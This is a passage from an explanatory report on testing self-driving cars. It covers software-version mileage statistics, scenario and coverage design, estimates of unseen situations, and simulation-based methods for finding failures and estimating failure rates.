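The formulas also assume that the car does not change during the test. But developers update their software all the time, often because the test has revealed a fault. On a strict reading, each update resets the mile count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the car drove them on the same version of the software.

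Under this rule, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks collects 16 million miles per version. That is enough to draw some conclusions about the injury rate. To collect enough miles to assess the death rate, the company would have to freeze the software for more than two and a half years and leave known faults unrepaired.

The opposite policy is to carry all the old miles forward on the ground that each version improves on the last. Updates usually do improve the system, but retraining a neural network can also change its behaviour in situations that the engineers were not trying to fix. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to calculate what the old miles are worth when the assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, that the new version is no worse. In their example the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough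 to approve it with 90% prior confidence. The new version then needs

- no further miles, if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one
- about 19 million miles without a death, if the assessor is 99% sure
- about 170 million, if the assessor is 80% sure.

So a 1% doubt about the update requires more than a quarter as much driving as the original test. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the 69 million miles depended on 90% confidence in the old version's design, while in the second calculation the assessor claims only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who can directly justify the same 90% confidence in the new design may ignore the old version and need only 69 million miles.

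More miles on the old version do not always help show that the new one is safe. After a long enough clean record, the old version looks nearly perfect, and the main concern becomes that the update may have made things worse. Certainty that it did not would remove the problem, but an assessor who can only test the new network has little basis for that certainty.

After a failure is repaired, testers can either discard the old record and start again, or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. In the classical calculation for deaths, which option is stricter depends on when the failure happened. After a death at 50 million miles,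 keeping the record means driving another 385 million miles without a death, while starting again means only 275 million. After a death at 200 million miles, keeping the record means another 235 million, so starting again is stricter. An authority could require whichever is longer, which would also stop a company from choosing its rule after the failure.

The monitor that can stop the car may also help here. If it catches most of the main system's mistakes and its own software stays the same, the overall crash rate might stay fairly steady while engineers retrain the network. But a retrained network makes different mistakes, and the monitor may be worse at catching those.

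Some analysts have instead tried to track trends across software versions, using events common enough to count. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from the system. Such a trend can help a company plan its testing, but it is weak evidence of safety, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash and a trend over past versions doesn't rule out a bad update.

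A more promising proposal is to expand the fleet as evidence of its safety grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that uses CBI to calculate how likely a system is to get through a limited period of future operation without a failure. A company would start with a few cars for a short time, so that few people are exposed while there is little evidence. Each safe period would justify a longer period or a larger fleet. Updates could also go to a small part of the fleet first. Measuring a death rate would still take billions of miles, but this approach would limit how many people are at risk while those miles accumulate.

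## Choosing the test scenarios and measuring what they cover

A car that just drives around spends most of its time in easy situations, so testers also stage hard ones. They describe the ODD, list the situations that can arise in it, turn each situation into a scenario with ranges of values, and pick tests from those ranges. The motorway cut-in on which the two driver models disagreed shows how this works.

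### From the ODD to a single test

Suppose a company designs its system for motorways at up to 130 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. The tester can't treat these conditions separately, because some depend on others. If the speed limit is lower in rain, for example, 130 km/h on a wet road is outside the ODD. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance on the new UN rules, would clarify that such links exist between particular values as well as between whole conditions.

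The list of situations comes from crash records, expert analysis and driving logs. SHRP2, the American study that supplied the near-crashes for testing the driver models, has a catalogue of 95 types of conflict. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses this catalogue to label the driving of automated cars. A cut-in could end as one of the catalogue's types of rear-end crash or sideswipe. But crash records mostly show what human drivers get wrong. Experts can add situations that may be harder for a machine, such as a cut-in by a lorry carrying other cars. Driving logs show how often cut-ins happen and that most end harmlessly.

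Testers then describe the cut-in more and more precisely. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on the statistics of scenario-based testing, distinguish four levels:

| Level | The cut-in at that level |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves out of the next lane into the lane ahead of the test car |
| Abstract | The same event in a fixed vocabulary that software can read: road type, lanes, vehicles, manoeuvre |
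| Logical | Test car at 60–130 km/h, other car at 40–130 km/h, gap of 5–95 m, sideways speed of 0.3–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Test car at 108 km/h, other car at 72 km/h, gap of 22 m, sideways speed of 1 m/s |

The ranges in this table are invented, but a real tester would take them from driving logs. Regulation No. 157 requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so someone has to decide which cut-ins are foreseeable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which fits a probability distribution to the recorded parameters and keeps the range that contains 99% of it. If a tester applies the 99% limit separately to ten independent parameters, about 10% of real cut-ins (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will have at least one value outside the tested ranges.

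The last step is to pick concrete tests. A useful test is one the car can pass, but not by doing nothing. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that tests any car would pass lead to false acceptance and that impossible tests lead to false rejection. The range of gaps in the table includes both kinds of test. At the speeds in the concrete scenario, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the other car takes 1.6 seconds to reach the test car's path.

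- With a gap of 5 metres, the test car is completely past the other car after 1.4 seconds, so it passes the test without reacting.
- With a gap of 8 metres, the cars touch even if the test car starts braking the moment the drift begins, because at model 1's braking rate it needs about 9.5 metres to lose the closing speed.
- With a gap of 22 metres, the test car crashes if it does nothing and avoids the crash if it brakes early enough.

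Only the last test reveals how well the system drives, although a tester might have assumed that a smaller gap is always harder.

### Too many combinations

The cut-in has had four parameters so far. Adding the curve of the road, its grip, the rain, the height of the sun, the length of the other car and the distance to the car behind makes ten. If each parameter takes ten values, there are ten billion concrete tests, which take about 12 days on 10,000 processors that each run one test a second. With fifteen parameters, the tests take more than 3,000 years. With the original ten parameters but twenty values for each, they take 32 years. These times are for one logical scenario, and a catalogue may contain hundreds.

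Even ten billion tests leave some values untested. If the distance between the cars increases in steps of ten metres, the tests include 15 and 25 metres but miss 22 metres, where the two driver models give different results.

Software testers have an established way to reduce the number of combinations. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter must appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Some test must combine a 25-metre gap with heavy rain, and some test must combine a 25-metre gap with a low sun, but no test has to combine all three. Ten parameters with ten values each have 4,500 such pairs, and one test includes 45 of them. The same idea extends to combinations of three or more values. A standard mathematical construction gives a set of 11ᵗ tests that includes every combination of t values, for up to twelve parameters:

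| What the tests include | Number of tests | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 121 | 2 minutes |
| Every combination of three | 1,331 | 22 minutes |
| Every combination of four | 14,641 | 4 hours |
| Every combination of six | 1.8 million | 20 days |
| Every combination of all ten | 10 billion | 317 years |

Pairwise testing can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters have particular values. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests can include at most 121 of them. So if the car fails only with a 25-metre gap, heavy rain and a low sun, the tests have at most about a 12% chance of including that combination. If the failure also depends on a particular value of a fourth parameter, the chance is about 1%.

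Few failures in ordinary software depend on many values at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failure reports for several kinds of program, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two values were enough to trigger about 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the program, and no failure needed more than six. This is a good argument for testing combinations of up to six values in conventional code, where faulty code often runs only when a few "if" conditions are met. The argument is weaker for neural networks, because their output can depend on thousands of pixels together.

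### What coverage measures count

Testers need to measure coverage, meaning how much of the ODD their chosen tests represent. They can label each scenario with terms such as "rain", "night" or "tunnel" and count how many of the ODD's labels appear at least once. They can also divide each parameter's range into intervals and count how many the tests have reached. Other measures count the classes of scenario tested, or the behavioural competencies the car has shown, such as responding safely to a cut-in.

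De Gelder and colleagues report a proposal that coverage should be measured as a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. This gives a test team a clear target, but 100% is achievable only because someone has drawn up a finite list, and full coverage means coverage of that list. One measure they review counts each continuous parameter separately. A company could therefore test short gaps only in dry weather and rain only with long gaps, and still report full coverage of both gap and rain. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that coverage arguments usually consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most.

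Mühlenstädt and Bause tried to measure more of the traffic at once by representing each scene as a graph, in which the points are road users and the lines show who is following, beside or opposite whom. They searched for 18 typical patterns, including a cut-in, in 17,000 scenes recorded in American cities and 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The patterns accounted for only 62% of the road users, so testing every pattern would still leave out the other 38%.

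The comparison also revealed gaps in the simulated traffic. A car swerving out from behind another at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. The simulation also rarely combined some patterns that it included separately. Following and overtaking appeared together in 15.2% of the recorded scenes but only 1.8% of the simulated ones. The simulated traffic came from a script with random behaviour, so a carefully designed set of tests might do much better. But a tester who counted only simulated miles or scenarios could easily miss such gaps.

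Labelling real driving for these counts is expensive. Yildiz and colleagues had people label short video clips with the SHRP2 conflict types, used the results to train a large vision-language model to label more clips, and then trained a small model to reproduce its labels. The small model uses features already computed by the car's own perception system, which saves a great deal of computing. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the small model may also miss the encounter, so the count could be least reliable in the situations where the car is most dangerous.

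None of these measures covers the network's full input. A two-megapixel colour camera produces six million numbers per frame, and the ten parameters of the cut-in scenario fix almost none of them. The same concrete scenario could involve a white van against a bright sky or a black car with the road reflected on its door. De Gelder and colleagues point out that if a system's response depends on the colour of the vehicle in front, a complete scenario must specify that colour. Nobody knows in advance which details affect a neural network's response, so nobody can be sure that a scenario description is complete.

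Neuron coverage tries to avoid this problem by looking inside the network. It is the number of neurons that at least one test has activated, divided by the total number of neurons. If a network has 100,000 neurons and the tests activate 85,000 of them, neuron coverage is 85%. The idea comes from conventional software testing, in which a line of code that no test has run could contain an undiscovered fault. (Because it requires access to the network, neuron coverage isn't strictly a black-box measure, though testers can use it to choose black-box tests.)

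The evidence that neuron coverage helps find faults is weak. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated sets of tests designed to increase coverage. Increasing it led the tests to detect fewer defects and made their inputs less natural. This is understandable, because a neuron, like a single weight, has no separate function that one test could check. High coverage is no reason to approve a car, though low coverage may indicate that the tests are too similar to one another.

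### Estimating what nobody has seen

A driving log contains some information about situations that are missing from it. Suppose that a fleet has recorded a million encounters and sorted them into kinds, and that 500 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind:

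P(new) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of encounters) = 500/1,000,000 = 1/2,000

The reason is that 500 of the million encounters in the log are the only ones of their kind, and each would have been new if it had come last. An encounter picked at random from the log has a 500 in a million chance of being one of these, and the next encounter should have about the same chance of being new.

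At a chance of 1 in 2,000, a car that has 200 encounters a day would meet a new kind of encounter about every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would at first meet about 100 a day. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it fails when the fleet moves to a new city. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the encounters. If all cut-ins count as one kind, the list soon looks almost complete, but if every car colour and sun angle makes a separate kind, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, because a new kind of encounter may be harmless.

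Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may never make a car safe enough. His argument depends on how the surprises are distributed. In each of two hypothetical cities, an automated car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first city has 50 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 50 million miles, while the second has 50,000 kinds, each occurring once every 50 billion miles.

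A company tests for 500 million miles in each city and fixes every problem it finds. In the first city, it meets each kind of surprise about ten times, so it fixes nearly all of them. In the second, it also meets about 500 surprises, but almost all of them are different, so fixing them removes only 1% of the 50,000 kinds. The car still meets an unfixed surprise about once every million miles. The second city has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the total risk comes from events that are each extremely rare.

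A company can use the Good–Turing estimate to help tell which city it is in. If it counts only dangerous surprises, almost none of the kinds it sees in the first city appear exactly once. In the second, nearly all of them do, so the next surprise is almost certain to be new. Koopman's argument is much less worrying for a system that copes with situations it has never seen, for example by slowing down whenever it cannot identify an object, because such a system doesn't need a complete list. But the tester then has to show that the system copes with unfamiliar situations in general, using only situations that somebody has thought of.

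### What Regulation No. 185 requires

The new UN regulation requires "reasonable" coverage but does not seem to set a percentage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main clauses in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Under the quoted clauses, the safety case must explain how the manufacturer selected its scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets the manufacturer used to decide what is reasonable. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need a prompt response, and failures such as a broken sensor.

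The authority then judges whether the results from simulation, track and road together are enough to support the safety case. According to an annex that Foretellix quotes, coverage can refer to both the scenarios tested and the competencies the car showed in them. For the cut-in, a company would therefore have to report the range of gaps and speeds it tested, and could also report whether the car kept a safe distance afterwards.

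Foretellix, which has a commercial interest in a strict reading of these clauses, overstates them in its summary. It claims that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", but none of the clauses it quotes includes this rule, and one explicitly counts real-world testing towards coverage. Its claim that an authority could reject a safety case for insufficient coverage is better supported. However, the manufacturer chooses the metric and the target, so the authority has no fixed figure to judge the coverage against.

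A manufacturer could make its coverage look better by using broad categories. If it divides the range of gaps into two intervals, two tests are enough for 100% coverage, while 90 intervals would require at least 90 tests. An authority can compare coverage claims only if it knows how each manufacturer chose its intervals and why.

The guidance that will accompany the regulation may clarify the clause on combined coverage. In April 2026 the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed explaining it through four items: the operating environment, behavioural competencies, types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. The European Union's own 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is more prescriptive and sets the parameters that manufacturers and authorities must use for the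 relevant traffic scenarios. Common parameters make results easier to compare but can also encourage companies to prepare for the listed tests.

### When to stop, and how much risk remains

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop. Reaching a coverage target shows that the tests have exercised certain parts of the scenario list, but not how often the car will crash. Finding many faults isn't a sound reason to stop either, because fixing hundreds of them could barely improve safety if each one rarely causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

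They also show that staged scenarios don't always find dangerous faults faster than ordinary driving. Staging helps when it tests the dangerous situation more often than that situation occurs on the road. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, one of which is a cut-in with a short gap, and the car has a fault that makes it fail in 1% of these cut-ins. The 100 cut-in tests then have a 63% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If such cut-ins make up only one in 1,000 encounters on the road, 10,000 random encounters have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

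Random driving does better if the fault instead affects ordinary car-following, which might make up 30% of encounters. It is almost certain to find the fault, while the staged tests still have a 63% chance. This fault would also cause 300 times as many failures as the first. In general, staged testing with equal shares is better for situations that are rarer on the road than in the test plan, and random driving is better for the common ones, so a sensible programme uses both.

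Zhao and colleagues also give a way to connect scenario tests to risk. If θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in scenario class i, and pᵢ is the share of real encounters that belong to that class, the overall probability of failure per encounter is

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + θ₃p₃ + …

If the car fails in one of every 10,000 short-gap cut-ins, and these make up one in 1,000 encounters, they add one failure per 10 million encounters. A tester can run more of the difficult cut-ins, as long as the calculation weights each result by how often that cut-in occurs in real traffic. Testing could stop once the tester is sufficiently confident that θ, the overall failure rate, is low enough.

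The sum must also include the situations missing from the list, which is difficult because the tester can estimate how common they are but not how the car would behave in them. In the earlier example, these situations made up one in 2,000 encounters. If the car failed in only 1% of them, they would add one failure per 200,000 encounters, or 50 times as many failures as the cut-ins.

De Gelder and colleagues argue for scenario testing despite such gaps, because road testing alone would take billions of kilometres, while scenarios let a tester examine a particular danger directly. They consider coverage insufficient on its own and recommend combining it with measures of how dangerous, varied and common the scenarios are, then monitoring the cars after release. Measures of how common a scenario is could supply the shares pᵢ, but reliable figures for rare situations require a lot of driving.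 One dataset they cite covers 6,000 km, so a situation that occurs once every 100,000 km has about a 94% chance of being absent from it. De Gelder and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to validate the measures and work out how to combine them.

### When passing the hard test doesn't mean passing the easy one

Seiniger's warning that software may pass the worst case and fail an easier one has experimental support. Li and colleagues call a system "rational" if passing a hard test means it will also pass easier versions. They tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation, four with conventional modules and four with end-to-end networks, as the cars merged, changed lanes and crossed intersections. In each situation they varied the distance to an approaching car and the room left behind a stationary car ahead. Increasing either should have made the test easier.

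All four end-to-end systems sometimes passed a harder case but crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier one. In the situations where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. Among the modular systems, only Apollo had the problem, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. Changes that should have made no difference could also alter a system's behaviour. One end-to-end system, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

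Coverage arguments also assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely will behave the same way when a test starts partway through it. Li and colleagues call this "determinacy", and seven of the eight systems lacked it when braking. Apollo braked safely for an obstacle from 30 m/s, but when a test started at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed in the first test. At an intersection, the system supplied with the CARLA simulator crossed safely in front of another car, but it hit that car when the researchers restarted the test from a point it had driven through safely.

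If this happens in commercial systems, a pass at 22 metres is limited evidence that the car would pass at 24 metres, and testers cannot safely reduce the ten billion tests to a few of the hardest. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems to be rational and determinate, because current methods can't provide strong enough guarantees without these properties. But their evidence comes from open systems in a simulator, and commercial robotaxis may behave more consistently. Some of the braking differences may also come from starting a test mid-manoeuvre, when the software has no record of the preceding seconds.

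Li and colleagues found these faults by testing scenarios, which is a fair defence of the method. They varied the distances systematically and included easy cases as well as hard ones, and Regulation No. 185 also appears to require tests of both normal and critical situations. But this means that a tester who passes the car at a 22-metre gap would also have to try longer gaps, restart the cut-in partway through, and add cars that should make no difference. Each of these checks needs many more runs, so most of the runs have to take place in simulation.

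## Testing in simulation

A simulator can run the motorway cut-in thousands of times with slightly different gaps between the cars, and nobody gets hurt when the car crashes. But every simulator reproduces only part of the world, so a tester has to know which faults the simulator can reveal.

### What each kind of simulator can test

The simplest method is to feed a recorded drive into the driving software and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the software's plans don't affect the sensor data it receives next. It is cheap and uses real data, so it is a good way to check that a new version still detects every pedestrian the old one did.

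An open-loop test can't show where a small error leads. If a network steers 0.2 degrees off course at 108 km/h and never corrects itself, a car 1.9 metres wide starts to leave a 3.5-metre lane in less than eight seconds. In an open-loop replay, the car stays in the middle of the lane, where the human driver kept it, so the planned path looks almost right in every frame. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a simulator for driving networks, gives this build-up of errors as a reason for closed-loop simulation, in which the car goes where the software steers it.

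Even in a closed loop, the other road users may follow their recorded paths, which can produce false crashes. Suppose the human driver kept going at 30 m/s but the ADS slows to 25 m/s. A recorded car 20 metres behind then hits it four seconds later because the recorded car can't react. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which replays traffic this way, includes a sensible check. The simulated car completed all 90 test events when it followed the human driver's path, so the simulation did not make the events impossible. The check doesn't cover what happens once the car leaves that path.

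Simulated traffic that reacts to the ADS removes the false crashes, but the simulated drivers may not behave like people. If they always brake to let the ADS in, a system that forces its way into tight gaps will look safe. Some simulators control traffic with fixed rules, and others use models trained on recordings. A learned model may have been trained to control every car in the scene, but in a test the ADS drives one of them. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes extra training to help traffic models adapt to this.

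Many simulators leave out the sensors and give the planner a perfect list of nearby objects. In the van test, the planner would receive the dummy's exact position and speed the moment it appeared. A real camera system might need half a second to recognise a half-hidden figure, and at 40 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. Planner-only simulators are fast enough for millions of runs and can reveal bad decisions, but not errors in perception. An end-to-end network has no separate planner to receive the list, so testers have to simulate its sensor data.

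There are two established ways to create a simulated street scene. Artists can build a virtual town, as in CARLA, which gives testers full control, but the images may look artificial compared with the real ones a network was trained on. Alternatively, software can reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from camera recordings. The result looks real from viewpoints close to the recording car's path, but blurs and breaks up from viewpoints further away, which the recordings don't cover.

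### Worlds generated by a neural network

The newest simulators use a world model, a neural network trained on large amounts of video to generate the next camera images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from one real image, a text description of the weather and light, and a map on which boxes mark the other road users. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator updates the map, and the world model generates what the cameras would see next. The driving network responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

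World models can produce scenes that no fleet has recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) shows simulated encounters with a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. The model generates lidar data as well as camera images. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, simulates new traffic and new routes in recorded locations. The model fills gaps in the recordings using what it has learned about streets in general. This is useful for creating variety, but a test at a particular junction may include a wall or a sightline that does not exist there.

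The images also get worse as a run goes on, because each one builds on earlier generated ones. NVIDIA's score for the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. In NVIDIA's closed-loop tests, the model generated images in blocks of about half a second, and the driving network could revise its plan only once per block. At 40 km/h, the car travels almost six metres between plans. This would be a serious handicap in the van test, where a car that hit the dummy in simulation might have stopped in reality.

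The developers' evidence that these simulators predict real driving is still thin. NVIDIA ran four driving networks through 501 scenes, once in its world model and once in a reconstruction-based simulator. Both simulators ranked the networks in the same order by total incidents. But the test compared the world model with another simulator rather than with real driving, and it counted incidents only within four metres of the recorded path. Three of the four networks were the same model with four, two or one cameras, and NVIDIA had developed the top-ranked network from the world model.

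*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), by Xiaomi's developers, reports that their simulator ranked six versions of a driving network in the same order as real-vehicle tests did. It gives dangerous lane changes and late braking as examples, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score in the simulator went with fewer incidents on the road. With only six versions, however, the 95% range for the strength of the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A ranking is also less useful to an authority than to a developer, because a simulator that made every version look ten times safer than it is would still rank them correctly.

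Xiaomi also used its world model to train a driving network. The network collided in 0.4% of 1,000 simulated scenes, compared with 1.2% before this training. The tests used new scenes in the same simulator as the training, so part of the gain could come from the network learning the simulator's quirks. An assessor should want the final tests to run in a simulator the developer did not use for training.

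### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2021) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The first two help engineers decide what to repair, but an authority needs the third to compare the system with human drivers.

A search program looks for failures by treating the simulator as a function. It enters values such as the gap and the speed, gets back a measure of how close the car came to crashing, and uses the results so far to choose the next values.

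Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Engineers first used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Koren and colleagues (2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the van test it would work like this:

1. At every time step, the search program picks small disturbances, such as a change in the dummy's speed or an error in its measured position.
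2. The simulator moves the scene forward, and the driving software responds.
3. The program loses points for each disturbance, and loses more for rarer ones.
4. If the run ends without a crash, it loses a great many points, but fewer if the car came close.
5. Over many runs, the program learns to choose disturbances that lose as few points as possible.

The search loses −log p points for each disturbance of probability p. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the best score goes to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. A crash that needs three 1-in-10 disturbances (1 in 1,000 together) scores better than one that needs a single 1-in-100,000 disturbance. This steers the search away from absurd cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints at the car. But which sequence is most probable depends on the probabilities the tester assigned, and thousands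 of less likely failures may together cause more crashes than the one the search finds.

Bayesian optimisation is another common method. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict how dangerous each untested scenario would be and how uncertain that prediction is, then picks a scenario that looks dangerous or uncertain as the next test. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tried this on a conventional motion planner that had to follow or overtake a slower car. They first ran all 1,331 combinations of two speeds and a starting distance. The car left the road in 56 of these, and the planner could not compute a path in 52. Bayesian optimisation usually found an example of each failure in fewer than 100 runs.

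This is a modest result, because each failure made up about 4% of the combinations and a tester picking at random would have found both in about 37 runs on average. Greedy versions of the search, which kept testing near the worst result so far, missed one of the two failures in five of ten repeats with one measure of danger and in two of ten with the other. With six parameters instead of three, one search needed 472 runs to find a planner failure that random picks would have found in about 28 on average. Alternating between the two measures of danger made the search more reliable. Awasthi and colleagues also knew from the full set of runs which failures existed, and stopped once the search had found both, whereas a tester facing a new system doesn't know how many kinds of failure there are. The experiment didn't test guided search on failures too rare for random picks to find, which is where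 it is most valuable.

A search for failures can still produce a useful list of faults to repair. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on the planner of Apollo, Baidu's openly available driving system, and found 520 hazardous behaviours with 15 underlying causes. They patched four of the causes, and the problems disappeared. Their search used the structure of Apollo's code, so it was not purely black-box. Because it was designed to find failures, the 2.5% of tests that produced them is not an estimate of how often the planner would fail in ordinary driving.

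Search programs can also produce tests that are impossible to pass, like the cut-in with an 8-metre gap. According to Li and colleagues, most methods of testing critical situations don't account for what the car can physically do, so a tester should check that braking or steering could have avoided a crash before counting the crash against the system.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Suppose an ADS fails in one in a million encounters, and a tester wants to measure this in simulation. With N random runs and a failure probability p, the typical relative error of the estimate is

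1/√(Np)

For an error of 10%, the tester needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs. If each run lasts 20 seconds and the simulator works in real time, this would take 63 years on one simulator, or almost eight months on a hundred.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for it. Suppose the ADS fails only when a car cuts in sharply, the gap is short and a low sun shines into the camera. Each of these happens in 1 in 100 encounters, independently of the others, so all three coincide once in a million. The tester sets the simulator so that each happens in half the runs. Now one run in eight ends in failure. Each condition is 50 times as common as in real traffic, so the tester counts each failure as (1/50)³, or 8 millionths of a failure. The estimate is then

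1/8 × 0.000008 = 0.000001

which is the right answer. About 700 runs are enough for a 10% error, instead of 100 million.

The estimate can be far too low if the ADS has a kind of failure that the tester did not think of. Suppose the same ADS also fails in one in 100,000 encounters because it misclassifies a white lorry as sky, whatever the gap or the sun. Its true failure rate is then 11 in a million, but 700 runs have only a 0.7% chance of including this failure. In more than 99 test campaigns out of 100, the tester would report a rate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, and be wrong by a factor of 11. The error estimate would not reveal this because it is calculated from the same runs.

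Subset simulation does not require the tester to know the dangerous conditions in advance. It splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. To reach one in a million, it can use six stages of one in ten:

1. Run 1,000 random encounters and rank them by how close the car came to a crash.
2. Keep the closest 100. If the widest gap among them is 8 metres, about one encounter in ten comes within 8 metres.
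3. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters until there are 1,000 that come within 8 metres, choosing the changes so that the mix still follows the probabilities of real traffic.
4. Keep the closest 100 of these, which might all come within 5 metres, and repeat.

If a tenth of the encounters in the sixth stage are crashes, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 5,500 runs, because each later stage reuses 100 earlier runs, and gives an error of at least 23%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 30,000 runs, or several times as many in practice because the altered encounters resemble one another, but this is still far fewer than 100 million.

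This method works only if near misses lead towards the failure. The ADS that can't detect white lorries may keep a perfect distance from every other vehicle, so no near misses would lead to its failures. If no white lorry is among the closest 100 encounters in the first stage, the later stages will probably never include one. Ranking cases by difficulty can mislead for systems like the end-to-end ones that Li and colleagues tested, which passed hard cases and failed easier ones.

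In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues describe Ji and colleagues' version of subset simulation, which takes its probabilities from recordings of cars following other cars. Practitioners at the carmaker that worked with Song and Nouri's team said they already use similar techniques, but the large number of parameters in a real scenario limits these techniques.

Both methods also require the tester to know how common each condition is in real traffic. If the tester assumes that a low sun shines into the camera in 1% of encounters and the true figure is 2%, the first estimate will be half what it should be, and adding more runs will not correct it.

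### Teaching traffic to be dangerous

A tester can choose three dangerous conditions by hand, but the cars in traffic can make a huge number of manoeuvres at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make the choice. They began with a traffic model, based on recordings of ordinary driving, that gave the probability of each manoeuvre by the cars around the ADS. The network learned when to raise the probability of a dangerous one, such as a sudden cut-in. As in importance sampling, the researchers then corrected the crash rate using the ratio of the original probability to the raised one.

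Ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, fails at this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few that matter get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is the "dense" part of the method. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic, without biasing the result. They also used the method on test tracks with a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware among simulated vehicles.

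At the upper end of that range, 100 million runs shrink to 1,000, which would let a developer measure the crash rate of every new version. But the estimate is unbiased only for the traffic in the model. If drivers in the model cut in half as often as real drivers do, the method quickly gives a precise crash rate that doesn't apply to real roads. It also speeds up the measurement only of crashes caused by other vehicles' manoeuvres. If a network fails to detect white lorries, making the lorries drive more aggressively would not make it miss them more often.

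Later work from the same research group at the University of Michigan deals with the first problem. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan et al., 2023) describes a traffic model trained to reproduce the rates and types of real crashes and near misses, as well as normal speeds and distances. In 2025 the group released TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator that can create dangerous events, estimate crash rates and connect to other developers' driving systems. This lets someone other than the developer run the test.

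### Waymo's tests of its own system

Crash records are another source of dangerous scenarios. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's system in place of one of the human drivers. The system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, in 52 simulations, and the driver who had to respond in 39.

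| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
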